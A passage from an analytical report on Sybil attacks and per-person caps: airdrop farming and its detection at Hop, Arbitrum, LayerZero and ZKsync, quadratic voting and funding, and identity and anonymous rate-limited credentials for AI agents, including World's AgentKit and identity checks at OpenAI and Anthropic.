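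Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes a platform makes. If a quarter of the 9,800 innocent users appealed and all of them won, the platform would record 2,450 mistakes, or about 9% of the flagged accounts, when the true share is 35%. Random checks of flagged accounts, like those at Tuenti and Facebook, give a better estimate.

### The privacy cost

To find 20,000 Sybil identities among a million accounts, a platform must also collect signals from the other 980,000. Some of these signals can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people finding that a person loses 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. In the same research, behaviour and browser details together identified people among 100,000 users with a score of 0.869 out of 1.

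Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint leaves nothing on the user's computer to delete, so it can link visits that someone meant to keep separate. It could connect a whistleblower's anonymous account to their work account, even if neither was used to break a rule. A company that supplies fingerprinting to many sites could connect a person's accounts across all of them.

These drawbacks are easier to justify when someone is buying a scarce concert ticket than when they are reading a public web page. A platform can reduce them by collecting sensitive signals only when someone reaches a cap, using them only to enforce that cap, and deleting them soon afterwards. But early deletion makes it harder to recognise a banned owner who returns months later.

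Kroehl proposes a partial solution for registries that must keep permanent records but also honor legal rights to erasure. The public record contains only a coded form of each identifier, and the registry holds the key that connects the code to a participant. When someone requests erasure, the registry destroys the key, so the public record stays intact but is no longer tied to that person. This works only if the registry also deletes the original identifier and every copy of it.

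## Airdrops and token governance

In an airdrop, a cryptocurrency project gives free tokens to wallets that have used it, usually to attract users and spread voting rights over the project's future. Projects gave away about $4.56 billion in tokens in 2023, according to *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023). Most projects count wallets instead of people, and anyone can create a wallet for free, so someone who expects an airdrop has a reason to use the project through many wallets, a practice known as farming.

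Sybil detection in airdrops is unusually open to outside checking. A ticket site keeps its records private, but anyone can download a public blockchain's history, repeat a project's search for linked wallets and see where the tokens went afterwards. The blockchain doesn't show who holds a wallet's keys, though, so every count of Sybil wallets is an inference.

### What a farmed wallet earns

Hop, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, held an airdrop in 2022. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. A wallet qualified by making at least two transfers worth $1,000 or more in total. The basic allocation was about 330 tokens, worth $44 at launch. It doubled at $2,000 of transfers and tripled at $3,000, with a bonus for early use. Transfers beyond $3,000 from the same wallet earned nothing more, but moving $3,000 through a new wallet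 earned another $131 in tokens. The owner could pass the same money through one wallet after another and pay only the fees.

Luo and colleagues studied 150 groups, totalling 3,551 wallets, that users had reported to Hop and Hop had accepted as Sybils. Hop gave these wallets nothing for their transfers. If Hop had missed them, 104 of the groups would have earned more than they spent on fees, mostly by less than $10,000 per group, and the other 46 would have lost money. The calculation leaves out labour and software, so farming would probably have been profitable for fewer than 104 groups.

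The study relied on the accepted reports to decide which wallets shared an owner. In 83 of the groups, one wallet had sent funds to more than 80% of the others. That fits common control but doesn't independently confirm it, because shared funding is one of the patterns organisers look for when they check a report.

### Arbitrum: removing large clusters

Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum blockchain transactions more cheaply, announced its airdrop in March 2023. *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community*, by Nansen, the analytics company that helped design the airdrop, describes a points system. For example, a wallet could qualify by moving funds to Arbitrum, making more than ten transactions over two different months and still holding a balance when the project took its snapshot, the record of activity on which it based the awards.

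Qualifying wallets received between 625 and 10,250 tokens, so the most active user got about 16 times as much as someone who barely qualified. An owner with 17 barely qualifying wallets got more than any single wallet could.

The published method, *sybil detection*, links wallets that sent each other money, and links each wallet to the source of its first funds and the destination of its last. An algorithm divides these networks into clusters. The researchers looked for signs such as transfers within a cluster of more than 20 wallets, and a person checked the results for false positives. Nansen says the process excluded about 135,000 wallets and left 625,143 eligible.

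Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts* reports instead that the project "collapsed" each cluster into a single recipient. An owner of 400 wallets would get nothing if the project excluded them, but would get one allocation if it collapsed them, which is close to a cap per owner. If the 400 wallets belonged to strangers linked by mistake, collapsing them would be little better than exclusion, since only one of the strangers would get tokens.

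*Arbitrum Airdrop Research* (ChainCatcher, 2023) reports estimates from X-explore, a firm with its own detection model to promote. X-explore estimated that 148,595 Sybil wallets received about 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of Arbitrum's airdrop. If this wallet count and Arbitrum's count of the wallets it removed are both right, Arbitrum removed a little under half of the Sybil wallets that would otherwise have qualified.

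X-explore first grouped wallets that often sent each other money, which gave more than 60,000 groups containing 279,328 wallets and 48% of the airdrop. It then kept only wallets in large groups and those it had identified with high confidence on Ethereum and related networks. The original groups averaged fewer than five wallets, and many were probably one person with a few wallets, or a few friends. The estimated share received by Sybil owners therefore ranges from a fifth to nearly half of the airdrop, depending largely on whether someone with four wallets counts as a Sybil owner.

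Some of the missed groups were large. In one, 1,001 wallets had each withdrawn nearly the same small sum from the FTX exchange within two days, and together they received 1.04 million tokens. Arbitrum had removed exchanges from its network of links because they send money to thousands of unrelated customers, but this also removed the connection between these wallets. Other owners waited until after the snapshot to gather their funds. One address later collected 2.1 million tokens, worth about $3.2 million, from more than 1,200 wallets.

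The security company Beosin (2023) reports that some people accused Arbitrum of restricting real users while treating Sybil wallets as normal. Nansen gives no error rate for the human check, so it's hard to say how many of the 135,000 exclusions were mistakes.

### LayerZero: confess or risk losing everything

LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains, asked owners of Sybil wallets to identify themselves. Its *Addressing Sybil Activity* (2024) offered them 15% of their intended token allocation if they reported their wallets within 14 days. Owners who didn't report and were caught would get nothing. After the deadline, anyone who successfully reported someone else's wallets would receive 10% of what those wallets had been due.

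LayerZero defined Sybil activity broadly. Its examples included running tens or thousands of addresses, sending one cent back and forth between blockchains, and creating a worthless digital collectible just to move it around. A person with only one wallet could do the last two, so LayerZero was trying to exclude people who had used the service only to earn tokens, as well as people who held several identities.

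LayerZero, working with the analytics companies Nansen and Chaos Labs, initially flagged more than 800,000 addresses (The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues*, 2024). It warned that the list was preliminary and that it might clear some addresses as its methods changed (The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs identifies 800,000 potential sybil addresses in public list*).

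In *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop*, Qureshi reports later totals from LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, who said that roughly 1 million of the 6 million wallets that had used the service were farming, and that almost 10 million tokens would go back to other users. That is about ten tokens per flagged wallet, or $30 at the price a week after launch. Many of the flagged wallets were probably due nothing, so the number removed makes the filter look more effective than it was. The figures also cover only what LayerZero withheld, not what went to farming wallets it missed.

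Daily messages fell 90% after the snapshot, which The Block attributes to Sybil owners leaving. But traffic soon recovered to 300,000 messages a day, close to its earlier level of 348,000, so the fall is weak evidence of how much of the activity was airdrop farming.

### When an owner should confess

By the time of the offer, owners had already paid for their wallets' activity, so only the reward mattered. An owner due *R* tokens would get 0.15 × *R* by confessing and an average of (1 − *p*) × *R* by hiding, where *p* is the chance of being caught. Luo and colleagues show that confessing is better only if *p* is above 85%. A more generous offer lowers that threshold. If owners could keep 40%, they would do better to confess if they thought the chance of being caught was above 60%.

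Owners had reported up to 100,000 addresses by 13 May, four days before the deadline (ForkLog, 2024). That is about a tenth of the wallets LayerZero eventually flagged. Most of the other owners presumably thought they had a better than 15% chance of escaping detection, had nothing to claim, or didn't consider themselves Sybils.

In Luo and colleagues' model, an owner's perceived chance of being caught rises as more owners confess. Suppose this chance is 70% if nobody confesses and rises steadily to 100% if everyone does. Each owner should then confess only if they expect at least half of the others to. The same offer could therefore attract nearly everyone or nearly no one. Announcing many early confessions, as Pellegrino did, may persuade others to follow.

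The model assumes each owner makes a single decision, but an owner can confess some wallets and hide the rest. Suppose someone has 100 wallets, each due $100. Sixty are easy to trace and each have a 95% chance of being caught, while the other 40 each have a 30% chance.

| Choice | 60 easily traced wallets | 40 better-hidden wallets | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all | $300 | $2,800 | $3,100 |
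| Confess all | $900 | $600 | $1,500 |
| Confess only the 60 | $900 | $2,800 | $3,700 |

The owner does best by confessing only the easily traced wallets. This is the worst outcome for the project, which pays $900 to learn about wallets it would mostly have found anyway. However, if those confessions help the project trace the other 40 wallets, raising their chance of being caught from 30% to 45%, the owner's expected total falls to $3,100, which is no better than hiding everything. LayerZero required a signature from each confessed wallet, so it at least knew which wallets an owner had grouped together.

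Letting owners who confess keep 15% of their allocation can also encourage farming in the next airdrop. If a wallet costs $5 to farm and is due $100, an owner who is certain to be caught would normally lose $5, but one who expects to be able to confess would make $10. LayerZero announced its offer after the snapshot, so the offer couldn't attract new wallets to that round, but LayerZero said further distributions would follow.

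Luo and colleagues also derive a formula for the best share to offer. Oddly, the share in the formula falls as the project values reducing undetected Sybil attacks more, which makes the formula a doubtful guide for setting a real offer.

### Paying people to report others

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to search for wallets that the project missed, but it also pays them to accuse people on weak evidence. LayerZero tried to limit this with the rules in *sybil report*. Each report had to cover at least 20 addresses and explain how the reporter knew that one person or organisation controlled them. The method had to be easy to verify and unlikely to flag real users. But the bounty went to the first eligible report on each address, so reporters had a reason to rush.

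LayerZero soon received so many reports that it stopped accepting them for a day or two. ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* describes Pellegrino's suggested remedy, which was to require a bond of about 0.02 ether (then worth roughly $60 to $75) for each report.

If each wallet is worth $30 and a successful reporter earns 10% of the total, a report on 20 wallets would earn $60. If reporting is free and a script writes the report, even a 5% chance of success makes it worth filing. If the reporter loses a $60 bond when the report fails, it is worth filing only when the chance of success is above 50%. But a report on 2,000 wallets would earn $6,000, so with the same $60 bond it would be worth filing at a 1% chance. A flat bond therefore encourages people to accuse more wallets at once, which a bond for each accused wallet would avoid.

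A bounty also gives Sybil owners a second chance to collect. An owner who missed the deadline to confess could have a friend report the wallets and share the 10%. The project would still save most of the allocation, but it would be paying the owner for information that someone else might have reported.

Luo and colleagues analysed 198 reported groups from LayerZero, which contained 7,681 addresses that were not on the earlier lists. That is less than 1% of the number on the first list. If these groups cover most of the successful reports, the bounty added little to what LayerZero and its contractors had already found.

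### ZKsync: weighting by money

ZKsync, another network that processes transactions for Ethereum, deliberately filtered less in its June 2024 airdrop. ZK Nation's *ZK Token FAQs* argues that professional farms can make most of their wallets indistinguishable from real people's, so aggressive filtering would catch careless farmers and many honest users but miss the professionals.

The project instead based each allocation mainly on how much money a wallet had held and for how long. ZK Nation's *ZK Airdrop* explains that a wallet first had to meet at least one of seven conditions, such as trading ten different tokens. The project then averaged the wallet's balance over a year, counting money in lending and trading services double, and multiplied the result if the wallet showed signs of genuine interest, such as owning certain digital collectibles. Wallets due fewer than 450 tokens got nothing,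 and no wallet could get more than 100,000 for its use of the network.

If tokens are allocated in proportion to money, a farmer gains nothing by dividing $1,000 among 20 wallets, and may receive no tokens if each wallet falls below the minimum. But ZKsync then redistributed the tokens it had withheld from very small and very large wallets, which raised the minimum allocation from 450 tokens to 917. The published examples suggest that each qualifying wallet received the same extra 467 tokens. If so, the redistribution restored some of the reward for splitting, because ten wallets that barely qualified would have received 9,170 tokens in total, while the same money in one wallet would have earned about 4,970.

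ZKsync also looked for wallets with a common owner. It linked wallets that had sent money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange, and wallets that had received similar sums from the same source at about the same time. It removed only clusters of more than 20 wallets, and did not publish how many wallets this removed. It says that for every Sybil wallet people can identify, it excluded hundreds of others, but it could hardly have counted wallets that it considers undetectable.

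The only available estimate of what Sybil owners received from the ZKsync airdrop is a claim, reported by TokenRadar, that wallets on LayerZero's first Sybil list were due 135 million tokens, or about 3.7% of the airdrop. The estimate is weak because it relies on another project's preliminary list and leaves out farmers who weren't on it. Mudit Gupta, the head of security at Polygon, a rival network, said the distribution was probably the "most farmable and farmed airdrop ever". Messias and colleagues, who did some of their research while working at ZKsync's developer, describe one farmer who used more than 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to try to qualify.

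People also complained that ZKsync excluded real users. In one of the project's own examples, a wallet that met three of the seven conditions got nothing because its average balance was only $30. The project acknowledges that weighting by money wrongly excludes some people with little to invest. These users get no tokens, even if nobody accuses them of being Sybils.

| Airdrop | Main basis for allocation | Sybil wallets removed | Estimate of what Sybil owners still received |
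|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, 2023 | Activity | About 135,000 | 21.8%, according to X-explore |
| LayerZero, 2024 | Use of the service | Roughly 1 million, many probably due nothing | None |
| ZKsync, 2024 | Money held over time | Not published | 3.7%, counting only wallets on LayerZero's first list |

X-explore searched the whole Arbitrum airdrop for linked wallets, while the ZKsync estimate came only from checking names against an existing list, so the percentages can't show which filter worked best.

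### Two cases from 2025

In October 2025, wallets new to a test network bought a worthless test token there from a project called aPriori. About two weeks later, aPriori announced that holding the token qualified a wallet for its airdrop. DL News reports that several other researchers found similar suspicious activity, which makes this allegation better supported than most of its kind. The timing could mean that someone leaked the rules, or that a farmer guessed correctly, since projects often reward people who try their test versions. Nobody has established who owned the wallets.

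The sums were larger in the MYX Finance airdrop. According to Protos' *BubbleMaps says MYX Finance made $170M airdrop farming blunder*, the analytics firm Bubblemaps found 100 wallets with identical activity and inferred a single owner, who might have gained up to $170 million. The token's price had just risen about tenfold, so the tokens would have been worth around $17 million before the rise.

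### Who counts as a farmer

Researchers testing detection methods seldom have confirmed records of who owns each address. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) labels 23,240 of its 193,701 addresses as Sybils, based on manual analysis and clustering. A new method that scores well on this data agrees with those labels but may share their errors. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) uses data from Hop and infers that wallets have the same owner when their activity is similar and they also send each other tokens in a regular pattern.

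In *From Slang to Standards*, Li, Chen and Cai (2026) point out that "airdrop hunter" has no agreed definition, so one study may treat a wallet as a hunter while another treats it as a legitimate user. This makes accuracy figures from different studies hard to compare. With help from outside experts, they developed 15 indicators. Eleven suggest farming, such as opening many new wallets at once, and four suggest a real person, such as long-term natural activity. A shared standard would make comparison easier, but agreement among experts wouldn't show that they had identified the right owners.

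### Voting by token, by wallet or by square root

Airdropped tokens often carry votes on how a project spends its money and changes its software. Suppose one owner has 10,000 tokens and 100 other people have 100 each. The table shows the owner's share of the votes under different rules. Under the quadratic rule, a wallet's votes equal the square root of the number of tokens it holds.

| Rule | Owner uses 1 wallet | Owner uses 100 wallets | Owner uses 1,000 wallets |
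|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One vote per wallet | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Quadratic | 9% | 50% | 76% |

When votes are counted by token, splitting tokens among many addresses gains no extra votes, but a person who holds as many tokens as 100 others combined has as much power as all of them. Nansen found that five addresses held voting power equal to about half of Arbitrum's quorum, the minimum number of votes a decision needs. Some of these addresses belonged to delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders.

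Token voting also doesn't undo Sybil attacks on the airdrop, because a farmer keeps the votes along with the tokens. This probably had a limited effect at Arbitrum. The 253 million tokens X-explore identified were spread over at least 4,000 groups, an average of at most about 63,000 per group. Making a formal proposal required 5 million tokens, more than twice what one address had collected from 1,200 wallets. Many recipients also gave up their votes by selling their tokens.

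Token governance would have been much easier to capture under a quadratic rule, because an attacker can avoid the rising cost of extra votes by splitting tokens among many identities. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replays past votes at five projects and calculates what an attacker would have to spend to match the honest voters. At Arbitrum the cost falls from about $72 million under token voting to $24,000 under a quadratic rule, and at ZKsync from about $41 million to $34,700.

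These are simulations, and they assume that honest people would vote as they did before. A visible attack might bring out more honest voters, but turnout would have to rise enormously to make up for a cost that is 3,000 times lower.

A project can keep a quadratic rule if it controls who votes. Optimism, another Ethereum network, has used one to reward useful projects, and its voters can't divide their votes among wallets. But *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two real voters can still gain by working together. If each gives half their votes to the other's favourite project, both projects get about 41% more voting power than if each voter had supported only their own favourite.

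### Gitcoin and quadratic funding

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, uses a related rule to divide a pool of matching money. It adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the sum. For one donation of $100, the result is $100, so the project gets no matching money. For one hundred donations of $1, the result is $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. The rule is meant to reward projects that many people support, but one person who splits $100 across 100 wallets attracts the same matching money as 100 people giving $1 each.

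In practice the pool is limited, and projects share it in proportion to these amounts. Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and an honest project has 100 donors who give $1 each. A fraudster who sends $100 to their own fake project from one wallet gets nothing from the pool. If they split the $100 evenly across 100 wallets, they get half the pool, $5,000, and also get their $100 back. The fraud is profitable if the 100 identities cost less than $5,000.

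Gitcoin responded with Passport, which scores how likely a wallet is to belong to a distinct person. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users had to connect one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens, and could raise their score by locking up more. The survey says this prevents Sybil attacks, but bases that claim on how Passport works rather than on a measured fall in fraud. A convincing test would compare how much matching money went to linked wallets before and after Passport, using the same method both times. Passport's requirements make extra identities more expensive but not impossible, since people can buy social media accounts. An honest donor with few accounts and little money may also score worse than a well-funded attacker.

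*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposed the funding rule, names fraud and collusion as the rule's central weaknesses. It recommends checking identities, auditing projects that receive large sums through a small group of donors, and fining fraudsters far more than they took, because some won't be caught. Gitcoin could audit a project this way without linking every wallet on the platform.

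Even perfect identity checks would not prevent collusion. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes project owners who fund each other. Suppose two owners, both real people using one identity each, have $100 apiece. If each puts it all into their own project, neither project attracts any matching money. If each gives $50 to both projects, the matching pool adds $100 to each project, doubling its total to $200.

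## Attesting who is behind an agent

A platform can ask for an attestation instead of scoring wallets as Gitcoin's Passport does. An attestation is a checkable statement by a trusted issuer about who or what is behind an agent. It can contain any of three claims. The last column of the table shows what a broker would need to get credentials for 300 agents.

| Claim | What it establishes | What 300 credentials require |
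|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The agent acts for a particular legal person, either a human or a company | One name, or several companies if the platform adds up agents by name |
| Personhood | The holder is a real person | One person who passes the check 300 times |
| Uniqueness | The holder has no second credential from the same issuer | 300 people |

Only a uniqueness check limits how many identities one person can hold. An ownership claim lets a platform group agents under a name, but the broker can put some of them under another company's name. A personhood check stops programs with no human to help them, but the broker is a real person and can pass it every time.

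*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person who has received only one credential from that issuer, without revealing who they are. A website using these credentials would still be counting people rather than owners, since 300 people could all be working for one broker.

### Why a valid agent ID is not a limit

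*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID. The ID contains a unique identifier and information such as who deployed the system or what incidents it has been involved in. Before relying on an ID, a website has to verify that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. An encrypted connection protects against alteration, and a digital signature confirms the issuer. Matching the ID to the agent requires a further link between the ID and what the agent sends.

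None of these checks counts how many agents an operator runs. An operator who starts 1,000 copies of an agent can get a signed ID for each, and all 1,000 will pass. Chan and Kolt's team want every copy, or instance, to have its own ID, because an investigator may need to know which one caused harm. By their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. One wallet on Ethereum held 779 agent IDs, and all of them may well have been valid.

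Agent IDs help enforce a cap when they include something that one owner's agents share, such as a parent agent or a user. Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and would let agents without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a lower rate.

Identity binding can connect an agent to a user. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, attaching the caller's identity to phone calls that an agent makes, but they warn that people can remove such a label if it is only metadata. Removing it helps someone evade a cap only if unlabelled agents get as much as labelled ones, so an agent's owner has no reason to do it on a site that gives unlabelled agents almost nothing.

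### Standards for traceable agents

By 2026, official guidance in several countries included the idea that people should be able to trace an agent's actions to whoever authorised them. The technical standards are less advanced. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE ready for use. SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived certificate. It can tell thousands of copies of an agent apart without anyone enrolling them individually, but it does not limit their number.

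Companies already have far more machine credentials than people. Otsuka's team cite an analysis of 27 million machine credentials that found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 144,000, so a cap on each credential would hardly restrict the company.

Delegation is the part of this problem that matters most for caps. An OAuth token can record that a traveller authorised an agent to book a hotel. But if that agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, no standard reliably carries the traveller's identity down the whole chain, so the hotel site may give the third agent a separate allowance. No country has settled who is liable when such an agent exceeds its instructions.

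Another approach is Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent prove to a website which company's platform operates it. This helps the site recognise a well-known platform, but if the site caps the platform, all the platform's customers must share one allowance. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects extending Web Bot Auth to identify individual users, because websites could then track them.

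### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI requires verification for some of its products, models and features. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. Verification requires an original government photo ID and sometimes a selfie.

This rule is stricter than the original. When OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone who wanted 40 verified organisations within a year would have needed about ten IDs under the old rule, but would need 40 people under the current one.

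The rule doesn't limit how many unverified organisations someone can open. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the rule protects only the products that require the check. The rule applies to identity verification, which is separate from OpenAI's business verification. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check.

Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the photo ID and selfie. A customer verifying an organisation must supply its registration number and a person's photo ID. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states no limit on how many accounts or organisations one person or document can verify. Unless Anthropic enforces a limit that it doesn't publish, its check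 establishes ownership and personhood but not uniqueness.

A uniqueness rule could make bans much more effective. If each of the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool had needed a different person, and bans had applied to those people permanently, Alibaba would have had to recruit thousands more people to replace the pool. At $50 each, 5,000 people would cost $250,000, which a large company could afford. But recruiting them would take time, and any of them could tell Anthropic about the scheme.

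### World ID and AgentKit

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It checks that each person is unique by scanning their irises with a device called an Orb. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents, as Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*.

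The owner registers each agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a public directory called AgentBook, which links the wallet to an anonymous number for the owner. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses the directory. When an agent requests a search without an API key, Exa sends it a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet, and Exa looks up the owner's number and checks how many free requests the owner has left.

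On Exa, each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free page-content requests a month, however many agents they have. A cap of 100 per wallet would instead allow a person with 50 agents, each with its own wallet, 5,000 free requests of each kind. AgentKit doesn't limit paid use, so an agent that has used up its owner's allowance, or has no verified owner, can still pay for requests.

World also tested AgentKit on a sale of 500 hats, limited to one per verified human, and all of them sold. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and that nobody got an extra hat by using more agents. This shows that a per-human limit works in a real shop, but people have much less reason to cheat for a promotional hat than for a Taylor Swift ticket.

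Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, uses the same directory to let agents backed by a verified human use its better browsers. Using one directory for several services is convenient but reduces privacy. If an owner registers one wallet and uses it everywhere, Exa and Browserbase could compare records and see that the same anonymous person used both. If the owner also pays from that wallet, the payments create another record linked to it.

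AgentKit's usefulness depends on how many people have World ID. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists new integrations with Zoom, Tinder, Shopify and others, but notes that World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. A shop that sold only to World ID holders would turn away most of its customers.

### How a private rate limit works

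A platform can limit each person's use without learning who anyone is. Suppose a ticket site limits each person to six tickets, and a fan has a personhood credential on their phone.

1. When the fan enrols, the issuer checks that they are a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The phone creates a long random secret and gives the issuer a coded form of it, which the issuer adds to a list of members.
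2. When the fan's agent tries to buy tickets, the site sends its own name and the name of the sale.
3. The phone combines the secret with those names using a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse. The output is the fan's pseudonym for this sale.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the site that the pseudonym came from the secret of someone on the list, without revealing the secret or which member it was.
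5. The site checks the proof, looks up how many tickets that pseudonym has bought, and refuses any order that would bring the total above six.

If the fan buys four tickets through one agent and then tries to buy three through another, both agents present the same pseudonym, so the site counts the orders together. It refuses the second order because the total would be seven.

Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes this construction, with the app's identifier and the action as the public input. World calls the pseudonym a "nullifier". By default, each person can verify only once for each action, but Worldcoin's *Technical Reference* says an app's developer can change this limit.

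Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* lists the properties that make these pseudonyms work. The same person always gets the same pseudonym for the same action and a different one for a different action, and nobody can trace a pseudonym back to a person. Including the platform's name when deriving the pseudonym is essential for privacy. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* points out that apps could track someone who used the same identifier in several of them, and proposes hashing the identifier with each app's ID.

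The secret also has to be hard to guess. If it were a passport number, the site could hash every possible number until it found a match. The phone should create the secret and keep it, because an issuer that knew the secret could calculate the person's pseudonym on every platform.

The inputs to the hash also determine how long a site can recognize someone. If the site includes the month, everyone gets a new pseudonym on the first of each month and the count restarts. This suits a monthly cap, but it also gives a banned broker a new pseudonym. The site could enforce bans with a second pseudonym that omits the month, but it could then link everything that person did there from one month to the next.

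World has since changed its design. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the version released in April 2026 creates a one-time token for each verification to make it harder for services to track people. One-time tokens make a cap of one easy to enforce, but a cap of six requires a way to give each person exactly six tokens.

### Anonymous credentials for agents

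Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a proposed internet standard, solve that problem. In effect, the holder adds a number from 1 to *N* to the input of the hash and proves that the number is in that range. Each number gives a different pseudonym, so the site can't tell that two requests came from the same person. After *N* requests, the holder has to reuse a number, and the site recognises the repeated pseudonym and refuses the request.

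Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, proposes using credentials like these for AI agents. A user would log in to the AI platform that runs their agent, and the platform would vouch for them to an issuer, which would give the user an allowance. Each request the agent made to a website would use up part of the allowance. The website could verify that the user was within the limit without learning who they were.

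Privacy Pass can already do some of this with single-use tokens, which an issuer signs without seeing their contents. Each token takes up about half a kilobyte, so 1,000 requests require about 500 kilobytes. A token also can't safely be used at more than one site, since the sites could compare records. With ARC, one credential can generate all the tokens, and the limit applies separately at each site, so an agent with a limit of 100 could make 100 requests at each of 50 sites, or 5,000 in total.

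With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a hidden balance, which the site checks and changes each time the agent uses it. This suits a site that wants to adjust access as it goes, because it can add credit when an agent behaves well and refuse to return the credential when it doesn't. The agent has to wait for the updated credential before making another request. ARC lets an agent send many requests at once, so it is a better fit for an owner whose agents work in parallel.

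Currently, only a party with the issuer's private key can check either kind of credential. A credential that Cloudflare issues would therefore work only on websites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible, but with extra overhead.

Anonymity also rules out some familiar ways of dealing with abuse. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a similar system in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* for letting web agents in up to a set rate. They acknowledge in an April draft that a site could not keep a list of banned users or audit what a particular agent had done. The site could still limit what each agent did, which is useful when a platform has millions of customers and only a few of them use that site.

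All of this depends on the AI platform counting its own users correctly. If each account gets 100 tokens an hour, a person with 20 accounts on that platform gets 2,000. The cryptography would prove that every token was valid but hide that they all went to one person. Cloudflare argues that a platform has a reputation to protect, because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that hands out too many tokens. But cutting off a large platform would block its honest customers along with the abusive ones, which is the problem Cloudflare set out to solve.

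### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

A uniqueness check doesn't stop people from lending their credentials. A broker could rent them, much as Key allegedly bought Ticketmaster accounts from strangers. A broker who gained $18 a ticket would make $108 on six tickets, and could pay the credential holder $25 per concert and have $83 left for other costs. A holder who didn't want to go to that concert would lose nothing by renting out their credential.

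Agents make it easier to lend a verified identity because they are designed to act on someone else's behalf. With AgentKit, a verified person could register a broker's wallet as if it belonged to their own agent. The broker's software would then pass every check and look the same in the directory as an agent that really worked for that person.

One defence is to check that the person using the credential is its rightful holder. Worldcoin's older documentation lists this check as part of its highest level of verification. The check would stop a thief and make it harder to rent credentials in bulk, since each holder would have to be available when the broker needed them. But a holder willing to look into a camera for $25 would still pass. And if the owner has to be present for every purchase, using an agent loses much of its purpose.

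Another defence is to make lending risky for the holder. If a broker's misuse gets the holder banned from ticket sales for a year, $25 may not seem enough. The penalty deters people who buy tickets more than people who never do, and a broker would recruit from the second group. Still, a broker who wants 6,000 tickets under a limit of six has to find 1,000 willing people for the same sale, which is harder than writing a script that opens 1,000 accounts.

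People need a way to replace lost or stolen credentials, but replacement can undermine uniqueness. If a new secret gives the holder new pseudonyms, anyone who has reached a limit could report their phone lost and start again. The issuer can keep the old pseudonyms attached to the person, which requires a more complicated design, or limit how often people can get a replacement. World ID 4.0 faces this problem because it lets people recover their accounts and change their keys.

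### Forged documents and cheap companies

A uniqueness check based on identity documents fails if one person can present several of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and may ask for a selfie to compare with the photo on the document. These rules make forgery harder, but do not by themselves expose someone who returns with a genuine-looking passport in a different name.

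To catch that, the provider would have to compare each new face with every face it had seen before, which is much harder than comparing one selfie with one passport. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That error rate is excellent for comparing one selfie with one photo, but an honest newcomer compared with a million earlier customers would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of them. The error rate would have to be about one in a billion to bring that chance down to 0.1%.

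World checks uniqueness by scanning irises instead of documents, so a forged passport doesn't help someone get a second World ID. But people can't replace their irises if someone steals the data. A database of faces or irises is also a more tempting target than a list of email addresses.

Companies are a simpler problem, because anyone can legally form several. OpenAI may check a business against official registration or tax records, which would catch an invented company but not ten real ones with the same owner. Ownership registers would help only if they were complete and platforms could use them. A provider can require a different person to verify each organisation, as OpenAI does where identity verification applies. An owner could get around this by asking employees to verify the others. The rule would also make someone who honestly runs two businesses find a second person.

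When granting a small allowance, a platform could ignore companies and count only people. A business with thousands of customers would need a larger allowance, but it usually wants a contract anyway, and the provider can find out who owns it before signing.

### People without credentials

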